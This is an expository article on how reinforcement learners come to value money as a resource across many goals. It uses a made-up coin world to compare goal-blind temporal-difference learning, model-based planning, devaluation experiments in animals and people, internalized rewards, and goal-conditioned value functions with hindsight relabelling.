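# How reinforcement learners come to value money and other resources across many goals

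## The question and a small example: what is a coin worth to a learner?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner (an animal, a person or a computer program) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that arrives at a particular moment, say 1 when a chess program wins a game. Much of the theory concerns positions, places and possessions that give no reward themselves but lead to it. Money is one of the clearest examples. People can't eat coins or shelter under them, but they work for coins before they have decided what to buy. How does a learner come to value holding a coin, and what happens to that value when the learner has a goal it has never had before?

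The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this puzzle in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since it is worth only what it will buy. But he observed that many people come to desire money for itself. Their wish to possess it can become stronger than their wish to use it, and can keep growing as the desires it once served fade. Mill attributed this to association, in which people come to desire money because it has so often accompanied getting what they want. He offered no experiment, and "association" doesn't specify what the mind stores or whether that depends on what the person wants today.

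In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) ask the same question from a biological perspective. Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, they point out, which is too short for significant genetic adaptation to it, and people from cultures that never used money quickly take to it when they move into one that does. People therefore have no money instinct. According to what Lea and Webley call Tool Theory, money motivates people only because, and only insofar as, they can exchange it for goods and services. Their Drug Theory adds that money also acts directly on motives that evolved for something else, much as saccharin triggers the taste for sugar without providing nourishment. They argue that Tool Theory alone leaves several phenomena unexplained. In reinforcement learning terms, the two theories differ roughly over whether a coin only has value or has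 also become a source of reward. Ordinary speech hardly distinguishes "value" from "reward", so both words need definitions.

### Reward, value and goals

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) lays out the standard vocabulary. A state is a situation the learner can be in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on s and a, not on how the learner reached s.

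The learner receives a reward when it arrives in a state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the learner can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy.

A goal determines which states give reward. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) defines a goal g as one particular state, with a reward function R_g that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. Changing the goal changes the rewards but not the layout of the world. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a rat that runs the same maze hungry one day and thirsty the next. The rat prefers routes likely to reach food when it is hungry and water when it is thirsty. A learner whose goals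 change like this faces a goal distribution, which is the set of goals it meets and the probability of each.

The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward. Amir and his co-authors cite recent theoretical work suggesting that some meaningful goals do not fit this hypothesis, and they prefer to define a goal as a ranking of distributions over whole courses of experience. A reward of 1 is still enough to represent the goal of buying a loaf of bread.

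The equation that ties these terms together is the Bellman equation. With the goal written in, it reads:

V^π(s, g) = Σ_a π(a | s, g) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R_g(s′) + γ V^π(s′, g) ]

For a given goal, the value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the learner's possible actions and their possible outcomes. The optimal value, which is the value under the best possible policy, uses the best action instead of averaging over actions.

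A coin can have value only because of the second term in the brackets, which lets a state that never gives reward gain value from one that does. The goal alone determines reward, but value also depends on the layout of the world, the policy and the discount. A learner therefore has to estimate value, and the estimate can be wrong or out of date. If every shop in town stopped taking coins overnight, the true value of a coin would drop at once, but a learner's estimate might take much longer to fall.

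### The coin world

The coin world is a made-up example that nobody has run as an experiment. From Start, the learner can earn a coin, which puts it in state M (for money), walk to a field (F), or walk to a park (P). In M it can buy one of four goods: bread, a coat, medicine or a ticket. In F it can take bread for free, and in P it can sit with a friend. Buying a good, taking the bread or sitting with the friend ends the episode, which is one run from Start to finish.

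The learner receives a reward of 1 if it finishes with its current goal item, and 0 otherwise. Getting the coin and walking give no reward. Each training episode has one of four goals, bread, coat, medicine or ticket, chosen with equal probability. No training goal concerns the friend. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

When the goal of an episode is the coat, the best move in M is to buy it, which gives a reward of 1 on the next step, so M is worth 1. At Start, earning the coin gives a reward of 0 and leads to M, whose value is discounted once, so earning the coin is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The calculation is the same for medicine, the ticket and bread. For bread, though, the field is as good as the shop, so a learner at Start can take either route.

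| Situation | M (coin) | F (field) | P (park) | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: bread | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Goal: coat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Goal: medicine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Goal: ticket | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average over the four training goals | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| New goal: lamp, now on sale for one coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| New goal: the friend's company | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Old goal: coat, shop no longer takes coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

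(Gershman counts the reward of the state the learner already occupies, where the numbers here count from the next state on. His convention would make M worth 0.9 and Start 0.81 for the coat. The ranking of the states stays the same.)

The row of averages shows why M is a resource state. It gives no reward itself, but it makes several goals easier to reach. This partly explains why people work before they know what they will buy. Suppose the learner has to leave Start before it knows the goal, and finds out on arrival. Going for the coin is then worth 0.9, while going to the field is worth 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225, because the field helps with only one goal in four. The learner therefore does better by going for the coin, even if it doesn't value coins for their own sake.

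The average of 1 assumes that the learner knows its goal by the time it is in the shop. If it bought before knowing its goal, it would get the right thing a quarter of the time, and M would be worth 0.25 to it, no better than the field. The coin is useful because it lets the learner delay its choice until it knows its goal.

Now suppose the coin itself is rewarded, so that the learner receives c for arriving in M, on top of the reward for anything it buys there. This would be very hard to notice in training. The learner still goes to M for the coat, the medicine and the ticket, and on bread days it now always picks the shop over the field. But if its goal one day is the friend's company, the park route is worth 0.9 and the coin route is worth c. If c is more than 0.9, a learner with perfect knowledge of the coin world will fetch a coin it has no use for. This is not an error, because the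 coin route is worth more under its rewards.

A learner that gets no reward for coins might do the same thing on the same day because it has a bad estimate of the value of M. Enough useless trips to M could correct that estimate, but no number of trips would correct the learner that gets a reward of c for each coin. Mill describes a person who cares more for possessing money than for using it. That person could be like either learner, and observing their behaviour on one occasion would not show which.

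### Three tests

Three changes to the coin world bring out what a learner's valuation of M is made of.

- The shop starts selling lamps for one coin, and the goal is a lamp. The true value of M is 1.
- The goal is the friend's company, which only the park offers. The true value of M is 0.
- The goal is a coat, as it often was in training, but the shop has stopped taking coins. The true value of M is 0, and since there are no coats anywhere else, so is the value of every other state.

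The lamp and friend tests measure transfer, which is performance on a goal the learner did not train on, before any further learning. The friend test is cleaner because only the reward has changed, while the lamp test introduces a new goal and a new purchase together. (The friend test is a crude picture of friendship. Amir and his co-authors name care for others among the motives that a conventional reward signal may struggle to explain.) The coat test is not strictly a case of transfer, because the goal is old and the world has changed. It belongs with the others because it catches a failure they cannot, in which the learner would find nothing unusual however closely it examined its goal.

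No fixed attitude to coins gets all three goals right. A learner that always puts 1 on M gets the lamp right and the other two wrong. A learner that puts 0 on M whenever the goal is unfamiliar gets the friend right but the lamp wrong. It also gets the coat wrong, because a coat is a familiar goal.

For the coat test to be fair, the learner must also have had some sign that the shop stopped taking coins, because otherwise valuing M at 1 is the best anyone could do on the evidence. The test can then show whether the learner revises the coin's value in response to the news.

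### A planner passes, at a price

A model-based planner keeps a model of what leads to what and recalculates values each time it needs them. If its model is correct and up to date, it passes all three tests. In the lamp test, the model now includes a purchase that leads from M to a lamp, so M is worth 1 and Start is worth 0.9. In the friend test, no purchase at M gives a reward but the park does, so M is worth 0 and P is worth 1. In the coat test, every attempt to buy now fails, so M is worth 0.

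None of this takes much work in a world so small. From Start there are six complete paths, four through the shop and one each through the field and the park, and the lamp adds a seventh. But with five options at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million paths. A more efficient method is value iteration, which sweeps over all the states repeatedly, resetting each state's value to the highest available sum of next reward and discounted next value, until the values stop changing. In the coin world, this takes two sweeps. Carvalho and colleagues note that the number of operations per sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With ten actions, that is on the order of ten million operations for a thousand states, and a hundred times as many for ten thousand states.

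The planner must repeat this work for every new goal. After planning for bread, it can reuse its model for the coat, but none of the values it computed. Tree search reduces the work by looking ahead only from the current state and only along promising branches, and it has done very well at games like chess and Go. But Carvalho and colleagues judged in 2024 that model-based methods had had only limited success on a wider range of problems, because a good model is hard to learn and planning in a large world is hard even with one.

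The planner's success depends on its model, too. If the model still has the shop taking coins, the planner will value M at 1 when the goal is the coat and be as wrong as a learner that relies on stored values. But the model is easy to correct, because only the part describing that shop has to change. More of the stored values have to change. The coin world as trained has sixteen, one for each combination of four states and four goals, and seven of them change when the shop stops taking coins. M falls to 0 for every goal, and Start falls to 0 for every goal except bread, which the field still supplies. Carvalho and colleagues make the general point that a local change in the world usually requires only a local change in a model but affects many stored values, so a learner that keeps only the values may need a great deal of new experience to correct them.

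### What a learner might store instead

Instead of working out values on demand, a learner can store something in advance and look it up. Decisions then take little computation, but the learner can answer only the questions that the stored information covers. Three designs matter for the coin, and they differ in what they store.

The smallest design stores one number per state, so the coin world needs four. These estimates are goal-blind. Because the goal is not an input, the number at M is the same on the day of the lamp as on the day of the friend. A larger design stores one number for every state and goal, sixteen in all, or uses a function V(s, g) that computes such numbers from a description of the goal. How well the function works for a new goal depends on how it handles descriptions that were not in its training. The last design stores a vector for every combination of a state and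 a policy the learner has kept. The vector lists the discounted amount of each feature of the world that the policy will encounter from that state. With the four goods as the features and one policy for getting each of them, that comes to sixty-four numbers. These are amounts of bread, coats and so on, and to get a value from them the learner must weight each amount by how much its current goal rewards that good.

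The distinction between the first two designs depends on how the state is described. Gershman points out that one can always move a property of the learner, such as hunger, into the description of the state. If the goal is moved there too, "holding a coin" splits into "holding a coin and needing a coat", "holding a coin and needing medicine" and so on, so having one number per state becomes the same as having one number per state and goal. A value is therefore goal-blind only if the learner's description of the state leaves out the goal. In that case, the learner has a single number for M and has to learn it from its combined experience with all four goals.

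## One number per state: a temporal-difference learner that cannot see the goal

A learner with a single number for M needs a rule for changing that number after each trip to the shop. The usual rule is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves a state's estimate part of the way toward the reward that just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ R_g(s′) + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

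The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The prediction error, in brackets, is positive when a step turns out better than the estimate and negative when it turns out worse. Carvalho and colleagues give a version for pairs of states and actions, known as Q-learning. In the rule above, the subscript g appears only on the reward, so the estimate is goal-blind.

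### What the coin's estimate settles at

Suppose the learner has two parts. One receives the goal as input and always buys the right good. The other stores the value estimates, which do not depend on the goal and all start at 0. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, as before.

The first purchase gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so there is no next state to count. The prediction error is 1, and V(M) rises to 0.1. At the second purchase the error is 0.9 and V(M) rises to 0.19. At the third, V(M) rises to 0.271. Each purchase closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so after n purchases V(M) is 1 − 0.9^n. It passes 0.5 at the seventh purchase and 0.9 at the 22nd. V(M) is the same whether the learner bought 22 coats or a mixture of all four goods.

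The estimate for Start rises more slowly because it depends on M's. On the first trip, V(M) is still 0 when the learner arrives there, so Start's estimate stays at 0. On the second trip, V(M) is 0.1, and Start's estimate moves a tenth of the way toward 0.9 × 0.1, to 0.009. If every trip goes through the shop, Start's estimate has reached only 0.59 by the 22nd, against a true value of 0.9. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It means the learner doesn't have to remember whole journeys, but the reward is slow to affect the estimates of earlier states.

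An estimate stops drifting when the prediction errors cancel out on average. For a fixed way of behaving, that happens when

V(s) = Σ_g P(g | visit to s) × G(s, g)

Here G(s, g) is the discounted reward the learner collects on average from s onward when its goal is g, and P(g | visit to s) is the share of its visits to s with that goal. The estimate therefore averages over the goals the learner had when it visited s, which can differ greatly from an average over the goal distribution.

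Suppose first that the learner's visits don't depend on its goal, perhaps because someone else decides where it goes each morning. Each of the four goals then accounts for a quarter of its visits to each place. The shopper gets the right good every time, so V(M) goes to 1. The field gives a reward only on bread days, so V(F) goes to 0.25. Both values match the averages over the four training goals.

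With a fixed learning rate, the field's estimate keeps fluctuating. From 0.25, a bread day raises it to 0.325 and any other day lowers it to 0.225. Other days are three times as common, so these changes balance on average, but the estimate still typically varies by about 0.1 either way. Carvalho and colleagues note that Q-learning converges exactly, with probability 1, if the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. That result assumes one fixed reward function. For a goal-blind learner, the changing goals act like noise in the reward, and a shrinking rate averages the noise out.

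### Why the field can look as good as the coin

Now the learner can choose where to go. The part that shops knows the goal, so it has no reason to enter the field when it needs a coat. Suppose it goes to the field whenever it wants bread and to the shop on all other days. Every visit to the field then gives a reward of 1, because the learner never goes there when the reward would be 0. V(F) therefore rises to 1, the same as V(M).

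This is a selection effect. The cached value of a place records how well things went when the learner was there, and the learner chose to go when the place suited its goal. Being useful for many goals therefore does not by itself raise a cached value. For example, almost everyone who goes to a locksmith's shop needs a lock opened or a key cut, so nearly every visit succeeds. The shop's cached value could be as high as that of a wallet full of cash, even though the cash would help with far more problems.

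The number of goals a resource serves does affect how quickly its value rises. In 40 episodes, ten for each goal, this learner makes 30 trips to the shop and ten to the field. V(M) is then about 0.96 and V(F) about 0.65. The coin's value is higher at this point only because the learner has had more practice with it. After 200 episodes both estimates are above 0.99.

The error matters when the learner must leave Start before it knows its goal. The coin is then four times as good a choice as the field, but the cached value of each route is 0.9, so the learner has no reason to prefer the coin in the situation where it is most useful.

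Occasional visits to the field on days when the goal is not bread reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the learner enters the field on one in ten of those days, bread days account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or 77 percent, of its field visits, and V(F) settles at 0.77. To correct the estimate fully, the learner would have to track its goal on each visit and reweight the results, so the estimate would no longer be goal-blind.

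The coin's own value of 1 also requires the shopper, the part of the learner that chooses what to buy, to have access to the day's goal. If the whole learner is goal-blind, it can only guess what to buy, and V(M) settles at 0.25. Separate estimates for each purchase wouldn't help, because bread, coat, medicine and ticket would each average 0.25, leaving the learner no basis for choosing among them.

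### The three tests

After long training with the competent shopper, V(M) is close to 1 and V(P) is still 0.

When the goal is a lamp, the learner's estimate for M is right, even though it has never bought a lamp. But the learner would have given M a value of 1 for any goal, so the correct estimate is no evidence that it has learned that coins buy lamps. The estimate also doesn't help the learner pick the lamp once it is in the shop.

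When the goal is the friend's company, M still has an estimate of 1 and the park 0, which is the reverse of what they should be. A learner that chooses its route by these estimates fetches a coin. Even if the goal stays the same for many episodes, the estimates for the coin and the field shrink toward 0 but never reach it, so they stay above the park's. The learner has to try the park by chance to discover that it leads to reward.

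When the shop stops taking coins, V(M) is still 1. Even if the learner has read a notice on the door, the TD rule doesn't use that information. It updates V(M) only after the learner has been in the shop and experienced what follows. If each refusal ends the episode with no reward, V(M) is 0.9^k after k refusals, so it takes 14 refusals to fall below 0.25. The estimate for Start lags again and is still 0.53 after the 14th refusal.

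A higher learning rate would speed up the correction. At η = 0.5, three refusals bring V(M) down to 0.125. But the field's estimate would then wander by about 0.25 around its average of 0.25, compared with about 0.1 at η = 0.1. A goal-blind learner that reacts quickly to a change in the world also overreacts to each day's goal.

### Testing animals for cached values

Psychologists test for this kind of inflexibility with outcome devaluation, which changes what an outcome is worth to an animal while leaving the world as it was. Of the three tests, it most resembles the friend test. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical experiment. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where they find a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive,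 either by feeding the rats on them beforehand or by pairing them with illness. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing, so they can't learn during the test that it leads to food they no longer want.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, then tastes the pellets elsewhere and finds them disgusting. If it works out the consequences of pressing, it should press less. If it relies on a cached value, it should keep pressing, because all it has stored about pressing is what Daw and colleagues call "a scalar summary of its long-run future value". That number contains no information about pellets, so it doesn't change when their worth does. The rat would have to press the lever and get a pellet before the cached value of pressing changed.

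Rats show both patterns, pressing less for the devalued food after moderate training but continuing to press after extensive training. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods, however, stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the magazine, which is closer to the food than the lever press, also stays sensitive, though Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this weaker. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive however long they train. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive even after moderate training.

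Daw and colleagues explain this with a model in which a planner and a cache run side by side, and each tracks the uncertainty of its own estimates. The less uncertain one controls the action. Early in training this is the planner, because it can apply each new experience to every estimate at once, while bootstrapping carries new information back one step at a time. Later the cache controls the lever press, because each step of planning adds some computational error and looking up a number adds almost none. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the planner remains less uncertain and stays in control. Simulations of the model reproduced the pattern in the rats, although they were meant to match its shape rather than the exact rates of pressing.

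If the model is right, spending a coin is unlikely to become a habit. Planning is favoured because a coin serves several purposes and the purchase comes immediately before the reward. Earning coins is more likely to become a habit because it happens several steps further from the reward.

The lever experiments test the value of an action, but the coin is more like a thing or a place. Daw and colleagues cite a closer match, in which animals learned a new response to obtain a stimulus that had once been paired with food, even though the food had since lost its value. This suggests that the stimulus had its own stored value, like the tokens that remain attractive in some other animal experiments.

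### Does overtraining do the same to people?

For years the main evidence in people was a single 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. The 15 people who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than the 16 who had trained for one day. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, including two close replications, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

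| What people worked for | People | Less training | More training | How it lost its worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pictures of coins, worth points | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
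| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In all five experiments, people responded less for outcomes that had lost their value, and extra training did not reliably weaken that adjustment in any of them. In the shock experiment, for example, responses to the cue for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, while responses to the other cue fell by 2. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but its most heavily trained group was no less flexible than its least trained. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length had no effect on flexibility as if it had one, which de Wit and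 colleagues count as moderate evidence. Some people kept responding for snacks they no longer wanted, but about equally after one day of training and after three.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, ran a version with real money. Participants pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, which added to their pay. One group trained for one day, and the other trained for three days and completed six times as many blocks. Participants then read a message saying that one of the prizes would now reduce their pay. Among 107 participants, responding for that prize dropped sharply, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.166). The researchers also sorted participants into clusters by how much they had adjusted. The less flexible cluster contained 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three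 days, whereas overtraining should make people less flexible.

Researchers disagree about what such null results mean. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that two other teams also failed to replicate the 2009 result. Most of those teams' participants did not change their behaviour after eating their fill, however long they had trained. The teams concluded that people form habits in this task within a day, so further training could not show an effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many participants still wanted the snack because they could save it for later. When they reanalysed both data sets, they found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also adjusted their behaviour less. The correlations were small (0.20 and 0.28) and the analysis was not planned in advance, but the money experiment supports their reading, because most people stopped working for a prize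 once it clearly cost them money.

In another standard test, contingency degradation, the experimenter changes what an action leads to, so that responding now prevents the reward. This is closer to the shop that stops taking coins. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that this test does not detect habits in people either.

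The training may be too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) notes that everyday habits form over weeks or months in familiar surroundings, whereas most experiments limit practice to a few laboratory sessions. People may also form habits quickly but override them when they have time to think. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) gives evidence for this. When participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses, those with more training favoured the well-practised set more if they answered within about half a second to a second. At 2.5 to 3 seconds, the difference had mostly disappeared.

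People may still have cached values despite these results. A person who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack might have a stored value for pressing, or only a link from the picture to the key with no value attached, and devaluation can't distinguish the two. De Wit and colleagues also cite two studies in which a separate measure of cached-value learning did not predict how people behaved after devaluation. But the experiments do cast doubt on the idea that a few days of repetition are enough to stop people from noticing that a prize is worthless. A stale cached value is therefore not the most likely explanation when someone with a few seconds to spare pursues money they have no use for.

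### A reward that outlasts its source

A cached value is also limited as an explanation of lasting attachment to money. Refused purchases lower it, whereas the people Mill describes still want money after the desires it once served have faded. Their wish for money can last only if something keeps supplying reward.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that people learn to supply a caregiver's approval themselves. This would explain why children keep doing what a caregiver approved of after the caregiver is gone, when ordinary reinforcement learning implies that the behaviour should disappear. To model this, they put a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. The agent receives a penalty of 0.045 for moving forward and none for turning. For the first 6,000 episodes, a simulated caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the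 agent reaches the square, and then the caregiver leaves.

A standard deep reinforcement learning agent learns the task and then unlearns it, with performance dropping rapidly to zero. Once reaching the square no longer earns a reward, moving only reduces the agent's total reward, so its best option is to turn on the spot.

The second agent has an additional neural network, the internalized social reward model. While the caregiver is present, the network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's current state and action. When the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction replaces the caregiver's reward. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

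The internal reward also let agents learn in new surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Agents that could keep learning from the internal reward did better than agents whose learning had stopped, and about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. The suggested explanation is that predicting the reward for one action is easier than predicting a whole sequence of good actions, so the reward model may carry over to a new place before the policy does.

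Internalized praise differs from a cached value because it still acts as reward after the praise stops. If a parent joins the coin world and gives praise worth 0.4 whenever the learner gets a coin, the coin route is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 during training. Then the parent leaves and the shop stops taking coins. After enough unrewarded trips, a plain TD learner's value for the route falls to 0. A learner that has internalized the praise also learns that V(M) is 0, but the coin itself still gives reward, so the value of the route settles at 0.4. A cached value could have this effect only if the learner treated value as reward.

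The internal reward persists because the reward network is designed to train only on rewards that the agent stored while the caregiver was present, so it treats the caregiver's absence as missing information. If it had counted every later episode as a reward of zero, the internal reward would have faded too. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested simulated agents, not people, so their results show that internalizing a reward can solve the puzzle, but not that children do it.

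An internal reward can also be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward went up after the caregiver left, but it reached the square less often. The agent had found loops that the network scored highly but never led to the square. Each doubling of the number of feedback rewards cut the network's error about tenfold.

More feedback wouldn't help if the caregiver rewarded the means instead of the goal. In another of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's tasks, the agent has to move a boulder so that a second player can reach a goal, and the caregiver rewards the agent when the second player arrives. The researchers observe that a real caregiver might well give the reward as soon as the boulder was out of the way, because the agent has then done its part. Unless the agent could infer what the reward was for, it would learn that the goal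 is to move boulders. Likewise, a child whose parents praise each coin in the piggy bank only to encourage saving for a bicycle could come to find the coins themselves rewarding.

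## A value for every state and goal: universal value function approximators

One way to fix goal-blindness is to keep a table with a separate value estimate for each state and goal. With enough practice, all sixteen estimates in the coin world's table will be right, but the table has no entry for a new goal such as the lamp. To value the coin for a goal it has never had, the learner must generalize from the goals it has had.

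*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method that later work on this problem builds on. The method replaces the table with one function V(s, g), typically a neural network, that estimates value from descriptions of the state and the goal. An earlier system called Horde learned many value functions at once from the same stream of experience, but each was separate, so what Horde learned about one goal did not help it with another.

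### Two embeddings and a dot product

The simplest design joins the two descriptions together and feeds them to a single network. Schaul and colleagues mostly used a two-stream design instead. One network turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), called an embedding, and a second network turns the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The estimate is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

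V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g)

Two numbers per list are enough for the coin world:

| State | φ(s) | Goal | ψ(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (coin) | (1, 0) | Bread | (1, 1) |
| F (field) | (0, 1) | Coat | (1, 0) |
| P (park) | (0, 0) | Medicine | (1, 0) |
| Start | (0.9, 0) | Ticket | (1, 0) |

For the coat, the value of M is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the value of the field is 0. For bread, both values are 1. The first number in a goal's embedding in effect represents whether a coin buys it, and the second whether the field has it, although nobody gave the learner those categories.

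If the second network gives the lamp the embedding (1, 0), every state gets the right value for it. No embedding works for the friend, because the park's embedding is (0, 0), which makes the park's value 0 for every goal. Any other two-number embeddings that reproduced all sixteen values would also give the park a value of 0 for every goal, because its value was 0 for every training goal.

Schaul and colleagues trained the function in two ways. The direct method adjusts both networks together until their output matches the known values. The two-stage method first arranges the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and finds state and goal embeddings whose dot products approximate the entries. It then trains one network to produce each state's embedding from its description, and the other to do the same for goals. On a small grid world, the two-stage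 method learned about ten times faster than the direct one. A new goal has no column in the table, so its embedding has to come entirely from its description.

### What happened with held-out goals

The experiments scored policies on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best possible behaviour gets 1. In one, the goal was to reach a particular square in a small room with deadly lava, and the networks received both state and goal as grids of pixels. Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the goals. Embeddings of seven numbers were enough for a score of 0.9 on those goals, and the policies were also useful for the held-out half.

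When the function is trained on a random half of the goals, most of the remaining goals are close to ones it was trained on. For a harder test, the researchers used a maze of four rooms, training on goals in three of them and testing on goals in the fourth. The training data included states in the fourth room but no goals there. The function scored 0.24, give or take 0.08, which is better than random but far from the best possible.

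In both experiments, Schaul and colleagues gave the networks correct values to train on. They also had the system learn from reward, including in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Each goal there was to eat a particular pellet, and the goal's description was the pellet's position on the screen. After training on 29 pellets, the function produced value maps for five others that looked much like those Horde had learned for them directly. The researchers gave no numerical score for this comparison.

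Training on some goals also sped up later learning of others. In another lava world, a function trained on one set of goals did well on new ones after 1,000 further samples, compared with 100,000 for a function trained from scratch. This benefit is separate from transfer because it requires further training.

All these goals changed the reward but not the world, so the experiments resemble the friend test rather than the case of the shop that stops taking coins.

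### Lessons from failed attempts

When goals are specific, a learner can try for a long time without reaching one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from these failures. Suppose the learner wants a coat and picks up medicine by mistake. It can store the episode twice, once with the coat as the goal and a reward of 0, and once with medicine as the goal and a reward of 1. This hindsight relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the learner chooses but not what those actions lead to. It requires a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that lets the learner use actions chosen for one purpose to learn about another way of behaving. The learner must also be able to tell which goals a given state satisfies.

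Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the learner is penalized on every step until the row matches a target. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the problem for up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelling. Fifty bits have about 10^15 arrangements, so nearly every test target would be new to the agent. They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck, or pick up a box and place it. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Even when only one goal mattered, the arm learned faster if it trained on many.

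In the coin world, relabelling solves half of the friend test. Suppose the learner wants a coat, wanders into the park and sits with the friend. A goal-blind learner records only a failure, but one that relabels also records a success at getting the friend's company, so V(P, friend) rises toward 1 even though the friend was never a training goal. The learner still has no data on what a coin is worth to someone who wants the friend, because it relabels each episode with something that happened in that episode, and no trip to the shop ends with the friend.

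Relabelling can also make the coin look too useful. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this hindsight bias. In their example, an agent has to walk around a cliff, and random slips can send it over the edge. When it falls, relabelling records the failure as a success at a different goal, so the agent underestimates the danger and takes a shorter, riskier path.

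Suppose the shop accepts coins on only one day in five. M is then worth 0.2 to a learner that always wants a coat. If the learner replaced the goal of every failed trip, it would see the coat goal only on successful trips, and its estimate would rise to 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues reduce this error by keeping the original goal alongside the new one. Out of ten trips, each of the two successes then counts twice and each of the eight failures once, so the estimate settles at 4/12, or about 0.33.

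### The description of the goal decides what transfers

Schaul and colleagues "side-step the thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them, though that issue is crucial when a goal is new.

The least informative description is an arbitrary label, such as goal 1 for bread and goal 2 for the coat. Schaul and colleagues used such labels for both states and goals in one experiment. The function could still estimate a goal's value from a state where it had no data on that goal, using the goal's values from other states. But if the lamp is labelled goal 5, the learner has no values for that goal from any state. Suppose its estimate at M is a constant plus a separate weight for each label. Training from zero on the four goods sets the constant to 0.8 and each of their weights to 0.2. The weight for goal 5 stays at zero, so its estimate is 0.8 whether it stands for the lamp or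 the friend.

Now describe each goal by two facts, whether the shop sells it and whether it is edible, and let the estimate at M be

V(M, g) = c + a × sold(g) + b × edible(g)

Each fact is 1 if true and 0 if false. The shop sells all four training goals, only bread is edible, and M is worth 1 for each goal. The coat, medicine and ticket therefore require c + a = 1. Bread requires c + a + b = 1, so b = 0. The data don't determine how to divide the 1 between c, which applies to every goal, and a, which applies only to goods in the shop.

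Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error, does settle it. In training, c and a always apply to the same goals, so they change by the same amount. Both start at zero and end at 0.5. The lamp gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is right, but the friend gets 0.5 when the true value is 0. The coat still gets 1 after the shop stops taking coins, because its description hasn't changed.

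The friend's value of 0.5 depends on how the goals are coded. If "not sold" were coded as −1 instead of 0, training would again give c = a = 0.5, but the friend would get 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the learner instead had a feature for "not for sale", this feature would be 0 for all four goods, so its weight would never change and c would have to rise to 1. The friend would then get 1. All three codings contain the same information and fit the training data perfectly, but they give different values for a coin when the goal is company.

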